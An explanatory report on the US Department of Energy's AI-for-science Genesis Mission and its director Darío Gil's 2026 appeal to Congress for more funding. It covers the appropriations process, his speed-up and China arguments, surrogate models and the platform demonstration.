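# The Genesis Mission's request for more funding after its first year

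## What the Genesis Mission is and how Congress funds it

In November 2026 Darío Gil, the director of the US government's Genesis Mission, said that the programme was "limited by funding" and that he had been pressing Congress about it for months. Wilkinson (2026) reported the interview in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, published by the news site FedScoop on 23 November, a day before the programme's first anniversary.

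The Genesis Mission is a programme led by the US Department of Energy (DOE) to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its main project is to build the Genesis platform, a shared system of supercomputers, AI models, datasets and laboratory facilities that scientists would use to work on a list of national problems, from fusion power to nuclear clean-up. The order gave DOE tasks and deadlines but no money. Only Congress can provide funding, through a yearly budget process that was still unfinished for the current year when Gil spoke.

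### The department and the director

Most of DOE's budget goes to work other than energy programmes. Congress gave the department $49.1 billion for fiscal 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. More than half of that, $25.4 billion, went to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Another $8.6 billion went to nuclear waste and clean-up. The Office of Science, which funds most of DOE's basic research and research facilities, received $8.25 billion, about a sixth of the total. These figures come from *Energy and Water Development* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress by its research staff, the Congressional Research Service.

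Much of the research happens at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The department has 40,000 scientists and engineers, according to *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), given to the House science committee two weeks after the launch. The Office of Science supervises ten of the laboratories, the nuclear security agency three, and four other department offices one each, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Because the laboratories answer to six offices, Genesis work draws on several budget accounts, and no single line in the budget shows what the mission costs.

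Gil is both DOE's under secretary for science and the director of the Genesis Mission. As under secretary, he is the department's principal adviser on science and technology and oversees the Office of Science. He therefore asks Congress for Genesis money while also being responsible for the physics, chemistry and biology programmes that share the department's science budget.

Gil came to government from industry. In *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (2025), addressed to DOE and laboratory staff four days after the launch, he described arriving from Spain as a high-school exchange student, earning a doctorate at MIT and then spending 22 years at IBM. He became the twelfth director of IBM Research, one of the largest corporate laboratories in the world, and his team there put a quantum computer online for outside users in 2016. He also chaired the National Science Board, which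 governs the National Science Foundation. His plans for Genesis reflect his time at IBM. He told staff that private companies were building AI supercomputers for tens of billions of dollars each, whereas the government had once impressed people with machines costing billions. He called partnerships with such companies "our only path to success".

### What the executive order required

Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is a written instruction from President Trump to executive branch officials. It made the energy secretary responsible for carrying out the mission and for setting up and running the platform, and allowed the secretary to name a senior political appointee to manage the mission's daily operations. Trump gave general leadership of the mission, including the job of bringing in other agencies, to his science adviser,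 Michael Kratsios.

DOE had six deadlines to meet, all counted from the day of signing.

| Time allowed | Falls on | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networking available from government and industry |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose a first set of data and models, and plan how to add more |
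| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year, then yearly | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on progress |

Most of this is paperwork (listing, identifying, planning and reviewing) that existing staff could do on their existing salaries. The 270-day task, however, requires building something, and it is the only one of the six that Trump made "subject to available appropriations". An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum. The condition appears seven times in the order, in slightly varying words, and the last instance covers the whole document. The only expense the order assigns to anyone is the cost of publishing it, which DOE must pay.

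The order provided no money, as reporters covering the launch noted. In *The Genesis Mission*, Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the administration was counting on redeployed resources, so progress would depend on how well DOE could rearrange the computers, laboratories and research programmes it already had. They expected this to benefit some people and hurt others, including scientists who would lose computing time to other users.

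The order requires DOE to report each year on the platform's condition, the research results and any further needs. The report goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget director. The order doesn't require DOE to send it to Congress, so Gil has had to make his case there by other means.

### The aim of doubling research productivity

The mission's best-known goal, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from a DOE press release that McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, quoted the next day. Trump's order mentioned multiplying the return on public investment in research but gave no number or date. DOE had the doubling goal from the start, although Wilkinson counts it among those the mission took on over its first year. In his letter to staff, Gil added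 a harder goal for the national laboratories, which were to double in five years. That requires growth of about 15 percent a year, compared with about 7 percent to double in ten.

Productivity usually means output divided by input. Gil estimates the input to American research at about $1 trillion a year, with the private sector carrying out nearly 70 percent of the work. Output is much harder to measure, because counting papers gives a different answer from counting patents or new materials, and "impact" is even vaguer.

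The description of what the mission will double has also changed. In the press release, it was American science and engineering. By March 2026, Gil described it as the productivity and impact of research spending, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In a June speech covered in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), it was "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". Taken literally, the June version makes DOE responsible for results in thousands of company laboratories that it neither funds nor manages.

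Members of Congress asked early on how they would know whether the mission was working. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, recorded Gil's answer to Representative Jeff Hurd at the December 2025 hearing. Gil named several measures:

- how much AI computing capacity the mission has, in calculations per second
- how large its datasets are, and how ready for AI to use
- how well its AI models solve problems
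- whether scientists take the models up

None of these measures research productivity, though they are sensible things for a manager to track. Computing capacity is an input, so if DOE doubled it and its scientists made no more discoveries, Gil's first measure would double while productivity fell. Better models and wider use come closer to measuring productivity, but a scientist can use a model every day without finding anything new.

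In 2026, DOE was still looking for a way to measure a doubling of scientific productivity. At a summit for universities and science philanthropies, participants in one session were asked for their views on "evaluating productivity in science" and on measures of the advantage that AI brings, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026). In March 2026, Gil (2026) asked the Office of Science's advisory committee for a ten-year roadmap with milestones. His three questions to the committee covered the contents of the platform, the choice of challenges and the training of a workforce, but not how to measure a doubling. Neither Gil nor DOE gave a baseline year or a formula in any of these statements.

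Measurement is more reliable for individual projects than for the mission as a whole. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) requires applicants for small starter grants to assess in numbers whether AI gives their way of working a large enough advantage to justify a bigger grant. The department then makes a go or no-go decision, normally after six months. But a team that simulates magnets and a team that plans power grids will measure different things, and there is no obvious way to combine their results into a national figure.

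Some of the mission's narrower goals could also be checked. One of DOE's challenges is to use AI to bring nuclear reactors into service at least twice as fast and to cut their operating costs by more than half. Gil has given dates for other goals, including quantum computers that correct their own errors by 2028 and 100,000 newly trained scientists and engineers within a decade. The IFP analysis says Congress should fund the work once DOE has narrowed its list of 26 challenges and set numerical targets for those it keeps, and should then hold the department to the results. That order seems right. As it stands, the doubling goal gives members of Congress little help in deciding whether a particular sum is too small.

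### How money reaches a programme

The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. A president can tell DOE to build a platform, and DOE can use its existing staff and machines to do so within the limits Congress has set. Neither the president nor DOE can add new money without Congress.

Congress establishes a programme and its duties through a law called an authorization, which provides no money by itself. The money comes from an appropriation. Genesis was created by presidential order, without a law of its own, so a later president could cancel it with another order. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said he wants more appropriations for research and a bipartisan act that writes the mission into law.

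An appropriation ordinarily takes most of a year, often longer. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a small DOE agency with no special connection to Genesis, is a simple example of the stages in the cycle for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. ARPA-E funds risky energy technologies that might turn out to be important. Its budget was $350 million in fiscal 2026.

The budget process begins with the president's request to Congress. Trump sent his on 3 April 2026 and asked for $200 million for ARPA-E, a cut of 43 percent. The request has no legal force, but it sets out what the administration wants, and congressional committees compare their own numbers with it.

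The House and Senate appropriations committees act next. Each splits federal spending into separate bills, and DOE is funded through the energy and water development bill, about 80 percent of which goes to the department. The House committee approved its bill on 22 April 2026 and recommended $300 million for ARPA-E, well above the request but below the previous year's amount. By early July the full House had not taken up the bill. The Senate committee did not publish its own draft until November, more than a month into the fiscal year.

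A spending bill may give the Office of Science one large sum without dividing it among programmes. The committee sets out how it wants the money divided, down to single projects, in an accompanying document. The House committee calls this document a report; otherwise it is called an explanatory statement. It is usually not law in itself, but agencies follow it because the same committees will write next year's bill. For a programme like Genesis, which has no account of its own and is spread over several offices, the explanatory statement is often the only place to find a figure.

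Then the two chambers have to agree on one text, pass it and send it to the president to sign. They are often late. To keep agencies open in the meantime, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually holds spending at the previous year's level. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law for DOE on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into that fiscal year.

DOE was operating under such a stopgap when Gil gave his interview. It funds the department and its laboratories at fiscal 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December 2026. This can help an established agency such as ARPA-E, which can continue at roughly its old rate, above what both the president and the House committee proposed. A programme trying to expand is worse off because its funding is held flat. Continuing resolutions also usually bar agencies from starting activities that had no money the year before, including new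 offices.

There are two other routes, and Genesis has involved both. Congress can provide money outside the yearly bills, as it did in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. In his testimony, Gil thanked Congress for the AI money in that law, which he said had helped to "kickstart the Genesis Mission". Congress passed the law more than four months before the mission existed, so even the start-up money came from a statute rather than from the order.

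The other route is to reuse unobligated balances, which are funds that Congress has appropriated but the agency has not yet legally committed to spend. The administration proposed using balances left from the 2021 infrastructure law to pay for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis with $1.2 billion. Congress appropriated those balances for other purposes, so moving them also requires a new act of Congress.

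### Five kinds of figure

A dollar figure for Genesis can refer to any of five things, some much closer than others to money a laboratory can spend.

- *Requested*: the sum that the president asks Congress to provide.
- *Recommended*: the sum that a House or Senate committee puts forward in its bill or in the document that goes with it.
- *Enacted*: the sum that a signed law allows an agency to spend.
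- *Awarded*: the sum that DOE has promised to particular research teams, normally out of enacted money.
- *Pledged*: the sum that a company, another agency or a foreign government has said it will contribute.

Adding requests, recommendations, appropriations, awards and pledges together gives a misleading total. A request and a recommendation for the same office concern the same money, so adding them counts it twice. An award comes out of an appropriation that may already have been counted. It may also cover several years, while the appropriation covers one; DOE's larger Genesis grants run for three years. Many pledges are in-kind contributions, meaning goods or services instead of cash. The companies that back Genesis have mostly offered computing time, access to their AI models, and tokens, the units AI companies use to measure use of a model. The dollar value of such an offer depends on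 the price the giver sets, and DOE cannot use it to pay researchers' salaries.

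## Darío Gil's appeal for more money

In the November interview, Gil told Wilkinson that DOE was making good progress and working well with its partners, but that money limited the mission "at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He added that he didn't like complaining about it. On this account, the Genesis Mission can continue with its current funding but will stay too small to help the American economy as much as he thinks it could.

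### What Gil said about Congress

When the interview appeared, Congress had less than three weeks to settle DOE's budget for fiscal 2027 or pass another stopgap. Gil was on his way to the Capitol. "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress," he said, insisting that this had been true for many months. He said he works with both parties in both chambers, sharing details of the mission, giving demonstrations and offering technical help to the committees concerned. Such help usually means that an agency's experts read a draft bill and tell committee staff how its wording would work in practice.

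DOE had been planning the demonstrations since at least April. Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, said then that officials would hold them at the White House and in Congress because "sometimes people just need to see it", according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). A demonstration can persuade a member of Congress that the software works, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend because it looks much the same whether the next stage costs $400 million or $4 billion.

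Gil called Congress "indispensable" because, he said, Genesis is "a decade-long endeavor" that could not reach the scale he wants "without Congress making it their own". Ten years from the launch is November 2035, after the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. DOE will need about ten yearly appropriations over that period, and Trump can request the first few at most.

Gil gave no dollar figure in the remarks on funding that Wilkinson reported. Early in 2026 he named budget as one of four things a leader must keep in balance, along with mission, team and infrastructure, but declined to say what Genesis would cost, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). Coe, who was most concerned about the later years, said in April that DOE needed "a lot more" than the White House had allotted and that it was hard to define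 how much. The administration's $1.2 billion request covers only one office for one year. Without a total, a committee member can't tell whether $500 million would meet most of a year's need or a small part of it.

### From thanks to a request

Gil mostly thanked Congress in his first appearance before it as director of the mission, on 10 December 2025. In his written testimony, he thanked members for "decades of sustained bipartisan support" and called federal investment an "indispensable foundation", but he asked for no new sum. He also did not request more money when Representative Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, asked whether DOE should seek a one-time $10 billion for fusion research. He replied that fusion was a top priority and pointed to DOE's roadmap and to private investment, according to a summary of the hearing by the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025).

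Democrats raised concerns about funding before Gil did. At the same hearing, Representative Deborah Ross said the administration's cuts to DOE conflicted with the mission's goals. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, she and other Democrats warned that Genesis might lack the funding it needed.

By March 2026, Gil was telling Axios that the mission could not last without Congress. On 8 April, five days after Trump sent his budget request, Gil said at a CSIS event that Congress had given "fantastic support" but that the country would need more to stay ahead of China. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, noted that Gil was especially vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers.

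By 5 June, when he spoke to Axios, Gil was asking for more research money and a bipartisan law establishing the mission. In the same article, Navin Girishankar of CSIS objected that the country could hardly strengthen its science without reversing a four-decade decline in public research spending.

By November Gil's request had become narrower and blunter. In June he had spoken of money for science in general, but now he asked for "additional investment to make the Genesis Mission the success" it ought to be. He had also begun to describe funding as a limit on the work, which he had not done in his testimony. Events in Congress probably explain part of the change. In April he expected the mission's budget to grow, but by November both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion office. He had spoken with urgency since the first hearing, and he still hadn't given a total.

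Gil has not set out his whole argument in one place. Put together from a year of testimony, speeches and interviews, it has four premises:

1. AI can make research much faster.
2. The gain depends on scale, so a small programme will miss much of it.
3. China is moving quickly, and the United States could not recover the time it lost.
4. Companies, universities and other agencies can add to what Congress provides but can't replace it.

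If all four claims are true, Congress has a good reason to spend more, and soon. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### How much faster AI makes research

Gil made his largest claims at the December hearing, where he said that AI models were already running 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Zhang quoted him as saying that if an adversary adopted such methods first, "they won't be 10% better. They'll be 1,000x better". In February 2026 he said at the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, that AI could speed up scientific research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

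He gave specific examples in Scientific American's *Darío Gil*, an interview in a series on American scientists. One is the surrogate model, an AI model trained on the results of a conventional simulation of a physical system. The simulation can take weeks on a supercomputer, while the surrogate estimates the answer in a fraction of the time. Another is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers spent 50 years working out about 200,000 protein structures by experiment, and AI systems trained on those structures raised the number to more than 200 million within a few years.

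Both examples are real advances, but a faster step does not make a whole project faster by the same factor. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of a project's working time by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. The project as a whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes simulation 1,000 times faster, a project that spends half its time on simulation finishes about twice as fast, and one that spends 90 percent of its time on simulation finishes about ten times as fast. For a whole project to run 1,000 times faster, AI would have to take over more than 99.9 percent of the work, even if it did that work 10,000 times faster. Growing crystals, building detectors and waiting to use an X-ray source would have to take almost no time.

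The formula can understate the benefit, because faster computing can improve results as well as save time. A chemist with a fast surrogate model may screen a million compounds instead of a hundred and take a better one to the laboratory. DOE is also trying to speed up the steps between calculation and experiment. Gil told the House committee about a system in which a scientist asks a question and software then books supercomputer time, analyses the output and starts an experiment, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. On this evidence, doubling a research group's output seems plausible in fields where computing takes up much of the work, but the claim about a rival 1,000 times better does not follow.

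AlphaFold is also an awkward example for a request centred on AI computing. As Gil noted, it depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists set up in 1971, partly at DOE's Brookhaven laboratory in New York. Few fields have an archive like it. The example therefore supports spending on experiments and record-keeping at least as strongly as it supports spending on supercomputers.

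### Whether a bigger budget would bring bigger gains

Gil's case for scale rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources that go into an AI model and how well it performs. At Brookhaven in February 2026, he said that the problems best suited to Genesis have "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model for such a problem keeps improving as it grows and is trained on more data. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports Gil's view that teams working on these problems should get much more computing, data and expertise.

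Gil's example was a model for nuclear and particle physics that Brookhaven researchers were developing with 300 petabytes (300 million gigabytes) of data from the laboratory's particle collider. He said the model's results matched the pattern DOE was looking for. He also said there was a "massive" gap between the computing power that laboratories and universities had and what they could use.

Scaling laws usually involve diminishing returns. In many AI systems the error falls roughly in proportion to *C*^−*a*, where *C* is the amount of computing and *a* is a small positive number. If *a* were 0.1, ten times as much computing would cut the error by about a fifth, and a hundred times as much would cut it by a little over a third. Each further improvement therefore costs far more than the last. The extra spending may still be worthwhile if it makes a model accurate enough to replace an expensive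 experiment, but only research in the field can show whether it does.

Gil conceded that AI may not yet suit every scientific problem, because some lack the right data and others need methods that nobody has invented. More computing would do little for those problems. The argument for scale therefore applies to only some of the mission's 26 challenges, and it would be stronger if DOE said which ones.

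First-year results can add little, mainly because the research teams have only just started. DOE chose its first projects, nearly 300 of them, on 22 July 2026, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). That was four months before Gil's interview. If work began on the day of the announcement, a team with a starter grant would normally reach its go or no-go decision in late January 2027, and a team with a three-year grant would finish in mid-2029.

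DOE made one earlier round of awards, worth $320 million, in December 2025. Zhang pointed out that the awards covered both new work and programmes already planned, some of which DOE had opened to applicants in 2024. If one of the funded projects produces a discovery, it will be hard to say how much credit belongs to Genesis.

On the anniversary, the Department of Energy described the first year as a time of "building the capabilities, partnerships, and national community" that the mission needs. Such progress can show that the department runs a large programme competently, which is most of what Gil claimed in November when he said "we're executing well". It can also show that scientists want the money. Gil counted more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the department. But competence and demand are not evidence of what a second billion dollars would produce.

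To find that out, DOE would have to compare results at different levels of spending. It could train the same model at two sizes and test both against new experimental data. It could also compare the later work of teams that narrowly won grants with that of teams that narrowly missed them. With several thousand unsuccessful proposals, it should have enough cases.

DOE should decide in advance what counts as success. At present, Gil could cite a strong first year as a reason to expand and blame a weak one on too little money. He told Representative Jeff Hurd in December that Congress should assess progress every quarter, according to Nimitz Tech, but the measures he offered would rise with a larger budget even if scientists didn't discover more.

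### China and lost time

Gil has offered more warnings than evidence about China. He told the House committee that the country was "racing ahead to outpace us if they can" but gave no figures. At CSIS in April, he said that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time" and spoke of "strategic surprise", an advance by a rival so profound that the United States could not recover.

Others have made the case in more detail. In CSIS's analysis of the launch, Girishankar and Borges wrote that China was keeping pace with the United States, and in places passing it, in scientific publications, advanced research facilities, the training of researchers and AI systems for discovery. Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of the fusion company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said in April that China was far ahead in backing the first commercial-scale fusion plants, according to Semafor's *US top fusion CEO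 says Washington losing race to China* (2026). His company stands to gain from more support for such plants, and he was talking about construction, which better AI models can only partly help with.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the idea that AI is a race won by whichever side finishes first. Like electricity, AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use. Ding argues that such a technology makes a country powerful only after it has spread through the economy, which takes decades. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he contrasted this "diffusion marathon" with an "innovation sprint" towards a single breakthrough. He used electricity as a historical example. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator, but by 1970 the United States had spread the technology most widely. Even in the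 United States, the gain in productivity came four decades after the first electric dynamo.

Ding (2023) supported the distinction with numbers in his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He separated the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into those that measure invention and those that measure the spread of technology. He then averaged each country's rankings, so a lower number is better.

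| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Invention (innovation capacity) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Spread (diffusion capacity) | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China nearly matched the United States at inventing technologies but lagged well behind at putting them to use. If that gap decides the competition, a year's delay in funding Genesis would be a setback but not a permanent loss. Ding also complained that the government usually responds to any strategic technology by raising research spending. He would put more into community colleges and services that help small businesses adopt AI.

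His figures come from 2020, and China has changed since. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, that Chinese laboratories publish most of their models openly and charge far less than foreign competitors, which has sped up the adoption of Chinese AI around the world. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that China's leaders want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for human-level AI (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Their approach seems to fit the marathon that Ding describes.

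Surveys of AI use are harder to interpret. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China and 26.3 percent in the United States used AI, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. China still had more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million, because its population is much larger.

Ding himself said that his argument concerns long-run economic growth and has less bearing on military power, where being first may matter more. Genesis includes work for the agency that maintains the nuclear warheads, so Gil's warning about surprise is stronger for that work than for batteries or crop science.

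For the civilian side, Ding's view is more a reason to spend differently than to spend nothing. Genesis is partly a programme for spreading AI among scientists. Gil's plan to train 100,000 people over a decade fits Ding's advice well, as do shared datasets that universities and small companies can use. A supercomputer that only a few national laboratories can use fits it less well. Members of Congress who accept the China argument still have to ask which parts of the mission it supports.

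### What partners can't supply

Gil is asking Congress to pay only part of the cost. When Representative Keith Self asked him in December how companies would share the costs, he answered that private investment was necessary. Companies would help build computing capacity at the national laboratories in return for a share of its use. By the November interview, companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, and about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. "Everybody can contribute, but there's no doubt we're limited," Gil told Wilkinson.

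Gil is right that contributions from agencies and companies are a weak substitute for money from Congress. Agencies can commit only what Congress has given them or may give them later, and they have their own work to pay for. Much of the companies' share comes as services. At DOE's summit in July, for instance, Google offered $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. Credits can't pay salaries, and a company can choose not to renew them.

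Gil's appeal fits badly with what he said in April about the rest of the science budget. Semafor reported that he defended the deep cuts Trump had just proposed to the National Science Foundation and to research programmes at DOE and elsewhere, arguing that AI was making research more efficient and that private capital was covering the gap. By November he was arguing that the mission needed more federal money even with companies' help. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he also denied that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

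Gil could reconcile the two positions by arguing that private investors will pay for work close to a product, such as a fusion plant, but only the government will build a shared platform for basic science. But much of what the National Science Foundation supports is also basic science, far from any product. Arguments about efficiency also apply both to Genesis and to other research. A budget office can cut funding for either if AI lets laboratories do the same work for less. If AI makes each research dollar produce more, that is a reason to spend more on every field where it does so, including fields outside the mission.

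## The computing platform and data the money would pay for

Gil's case for a bigger budget depends heavily on the Genesis platform, which the Department of Energy (DOE) formally calls the American Science and Security Platform. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes it as "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". Many of its parts are older than the mission and are in laboratories across the country. New money would pay for connecting them, adding much larger AI computers and preparing decades of data to train AI models.

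### The parts of the platform

According to the Department of Energy, three teams drawn from the national laboratories are building the platform, one each for infrastructure, data and AI models. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) adds in workshop slides that scientists who use the platform should also extend it, so that later teams can use their work.

DOE has long experience with the supercomputers that do the calculations. In 2022 its Exascale Computing Project produced the first American computer able to perform a billion billion calculations a second. Zhang reported that Gil told Brookhaven staff the project had succeeded but had centred too much on DOE's computing office, with less thought for how physicists, chemists and biologists would use the result.

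Much of what these machines run is simulation code, which turns the equations for a physical system, such as a reactor core or a power grid, into arithmetic to calculate how the system will behave. The platform adds AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to set up and run simulations for scientists.

The platform includes both general-purpose AI models that companies sell and models trained on scientific data. The Department of Energy (DOE) wants to give away some of the scientific models. In August 2026 it announced a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with the AI company Arcee, according to DOE.

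The remaining parts are the datasets and the instruments that produce them. DOE runs 28 user facilities, which are large installations, such as X-ray sources and particle accelerators, where outside scientists can book time. A fast research network, ESnet, already links them to one another and to the 17 laboratories. But a scientist interviewed for Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026) calls their data and computing power "extraordinary but fragmented". DOE is building the American Science Cloud, a layer of shared software and services, to connect these resources for unclassified research. Berkeley Lab dates the cloud's launch to October 2025, a month before Trump created the mission.

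### A power-grid study, step by step

Gil has described one task in enough detail to follow. Engineers want to know where new equipment could connect to the Texas transmission grid without overloading it. By his account in Power Magazine, the grid has 2,000 nodes, more than 1,000 possible connection points and 4,000 contingencies, which are failures such as the loss of a line. The engineers also want to test ten different days of electricity demand at five-minute intervals. That makes 2,880 moments, so the number of cases is

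1,000 × 4,000 × 2,880 ≈ 11.5 billion,

which Gil rounded to 10 billion.

Each case needs a power-flow calculation, which finds the voltage at every node and the load on every line. For each node *i* the computer has to satisfy

*P*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ Σₖ *V*ₖ (*G*ᵢₖ cos *θ*ᵢₖ + *B*ᵢₖ sin *θ*ᵢₖ),

where *P*ᵢ is the power entering the grid at that node, *V* is voltage, *θ*ᵢₖ is the difference in phase between nodes *i* and *k*, and *G* and *B* describe the lines between them. A second equation of the same kind covers reactive power, which grids need to hold their voltage steady. Every node's voltage also appears in its neighbours' equations, so the computer can't solve them one at a time. It guesses all the voltages, measures the error, corrects the guess and repeats.

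With the tools that DOE demonstrated in July 2026, a study like this would go roughly as follows:

1. An engineer signs in with an account from their own institution.
2. They choose an AI model and receive a digital key for using it.
3. They bring together the grid map, the demand records and the list of possible failures.
4. An agent runs the conventional power-flow code on a sample of cases.
5. An AI model that has learned from such results estimates the answers to the other cases.
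6. The conventional code recalculates the cases that look close to an overload.
7. The engineer reviews the results and decides which connections deserve a full study.

Gil's example uses an AI model called Grid FM. He said the whole analysis would take 20 years with conventional methods, but the team expected to finish it in two months with Grid FM. That forecast implies a speed-up of about 120 times.

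The 20-year figure works out to about 63 milliseconds for each of the 10 billion cases, a plausible time for one ordinary processor. The cases don't depend on one another, so 1,000 such processors running in parallel could finish in about a week without any AI. A fair test would run both methods on the same hardware.

A grid study needs no laboratory instruments, but work in materials science or particle physics would also include experiments. To test that part of the design, Brookhaven was using data from its particle accelerators in February 2026 to build a prototype of the full platform. Its interim director, John Hill, expected the prototype within a few months.

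### How an AI model stands in for a simulation

Grid FM serves as a surrogate model, which estimates what a simulation would have produced. Researchers make a surrogate by running the simulation many times with different inputs, then adjusting the numbers inside an AI model until its estimates come close to the simulation's results. The trained model needs only a fixed set of multiplications and additions to estimate a new case, so it skips the repeated guessing and correcting that takes up most of a simulation's time. It can also handle thousands of cases at once.

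The saving depends on how often researchers still need the original code. If the surrogate is *s* times faster and a share *r* of the cases still goes through the simulation, the whole study speeds up by about

1 / (*r* + 1/*s*).

A 120-fold speedup requires *r* to stay below 1/120, or about 0.8 percent, however fast the surrogate is. In the Texas study, that share has to cover both the cases used for training and those that engineers recheck. Rechecking just 1 percent would take the conventional code 73 days on the hardware behind Gil's estimate, longer than the two months he gave for the whole job.

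Researchers have measured the speed-up in weather forecasting. In 2022 a team from Nvidia, Berkeley Lab and several universities tested FourCastNet, a model they had trained on a record of past weather reconstructed from observations and a conventional forecasting model. FourCastNet produced a week-long global forecast in less than two seconds. The team estimated that it used about 45,000 times less computing time than Europe's leading conventional model for a one-day forecast run 100 times from slightly different starting points.

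The test conditions somewhat favored the AI model. It ran on graphics chips, while the conventional model ran on ordinary processors. It also predicted only 20 variables, far fewer than the conventional model tracks. Training took another 16 hours on 64 Nvidia chips, but forecasters need to train the model only once and can then run it as often as they like.

Surrogates are least reliable on cases unlike their training data. Researchers at the University of Chicago and other universities tested this in 2025 by retraining FourCastNet without hurricanes of category 3 or above. They then gave it the early stages of category 5 storms, the strongest kind. It forecast much weaker storms than those that followed. When the researchers left out strong storms from only one ocean, the model forecast that ocean's strong storms better, because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

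The same weakness matters for a power grid. Engineers care most about rare combinations of failures, and few of those will be in the training data. A new cluster of data centres could also change demand in ways that past records don't show. Rechecking the cases near an overload helps, but it won't catch a dangerous case that the surrogate wrongly marked as safe. Engineers would need to recheck some of the supposedly safe cases too, which would use up more of the 0.8 percent.

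Fusion is harder still because an AI model of a commercial fusion plant has to rely on simulations and smaller experiments. Oak Ridge is using AI with simulations to design fusion power plants, and its director, Stephen Streiffer, told GovCIO Media in *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) that AI lets scientists explore designs for plants that don't yet exist commercially. If a simulation is wrong, a surrogate model trained on it will reproduce the mistake. Surrogates are still valuable for quickly narrowing down thousands of designs, provided that someone tests the best ones.

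### What DOE promised and what it unveiled

In February 2026, Gil promised a first version of the platform before the end of the year. He called it a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version that people can use. He also told FedScoop that DOE would show progress on AI supercomputers, agent software and data preparation. The executive order set a more specific goal of having a first working version applied to at least one national challenge by 21 August.

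DOE presented the platform at its Washington summit on 22 July, a month before that deadline. "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today," said Brian Spears, the mission's technical director. The department showed a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some in the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026).

The video focused on access. Users reach commercial and other AI models through a Model Access Gateway, which gives them a key without a separate purchase. They can also use simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools that let an AI model operate other software, and they can connect their own tools. They log in with their home institution's account through a single sign-on, which requires laboratories with different security rules to accept one another's logins. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge called the single sign-on an administrative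 challenge as well as a technical one.

These features are useful, and scientists who have waited months for a contract or an account will probably appreciate them. But a video of the controls is weak evidence that the platform speeds up research. A stronger demonstration would take one challenge from question to tested answer and compare the time and cost with those of the old method.

The platform's first users are the research teams that DOE chose for grants. The 278 teams announced in July come from 342 institutions, including national laboratories, universities and companies. DOE says it will open parts of the platform to other "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies", so the public won't have general access. However, anyone will be able to download the open-weight models.

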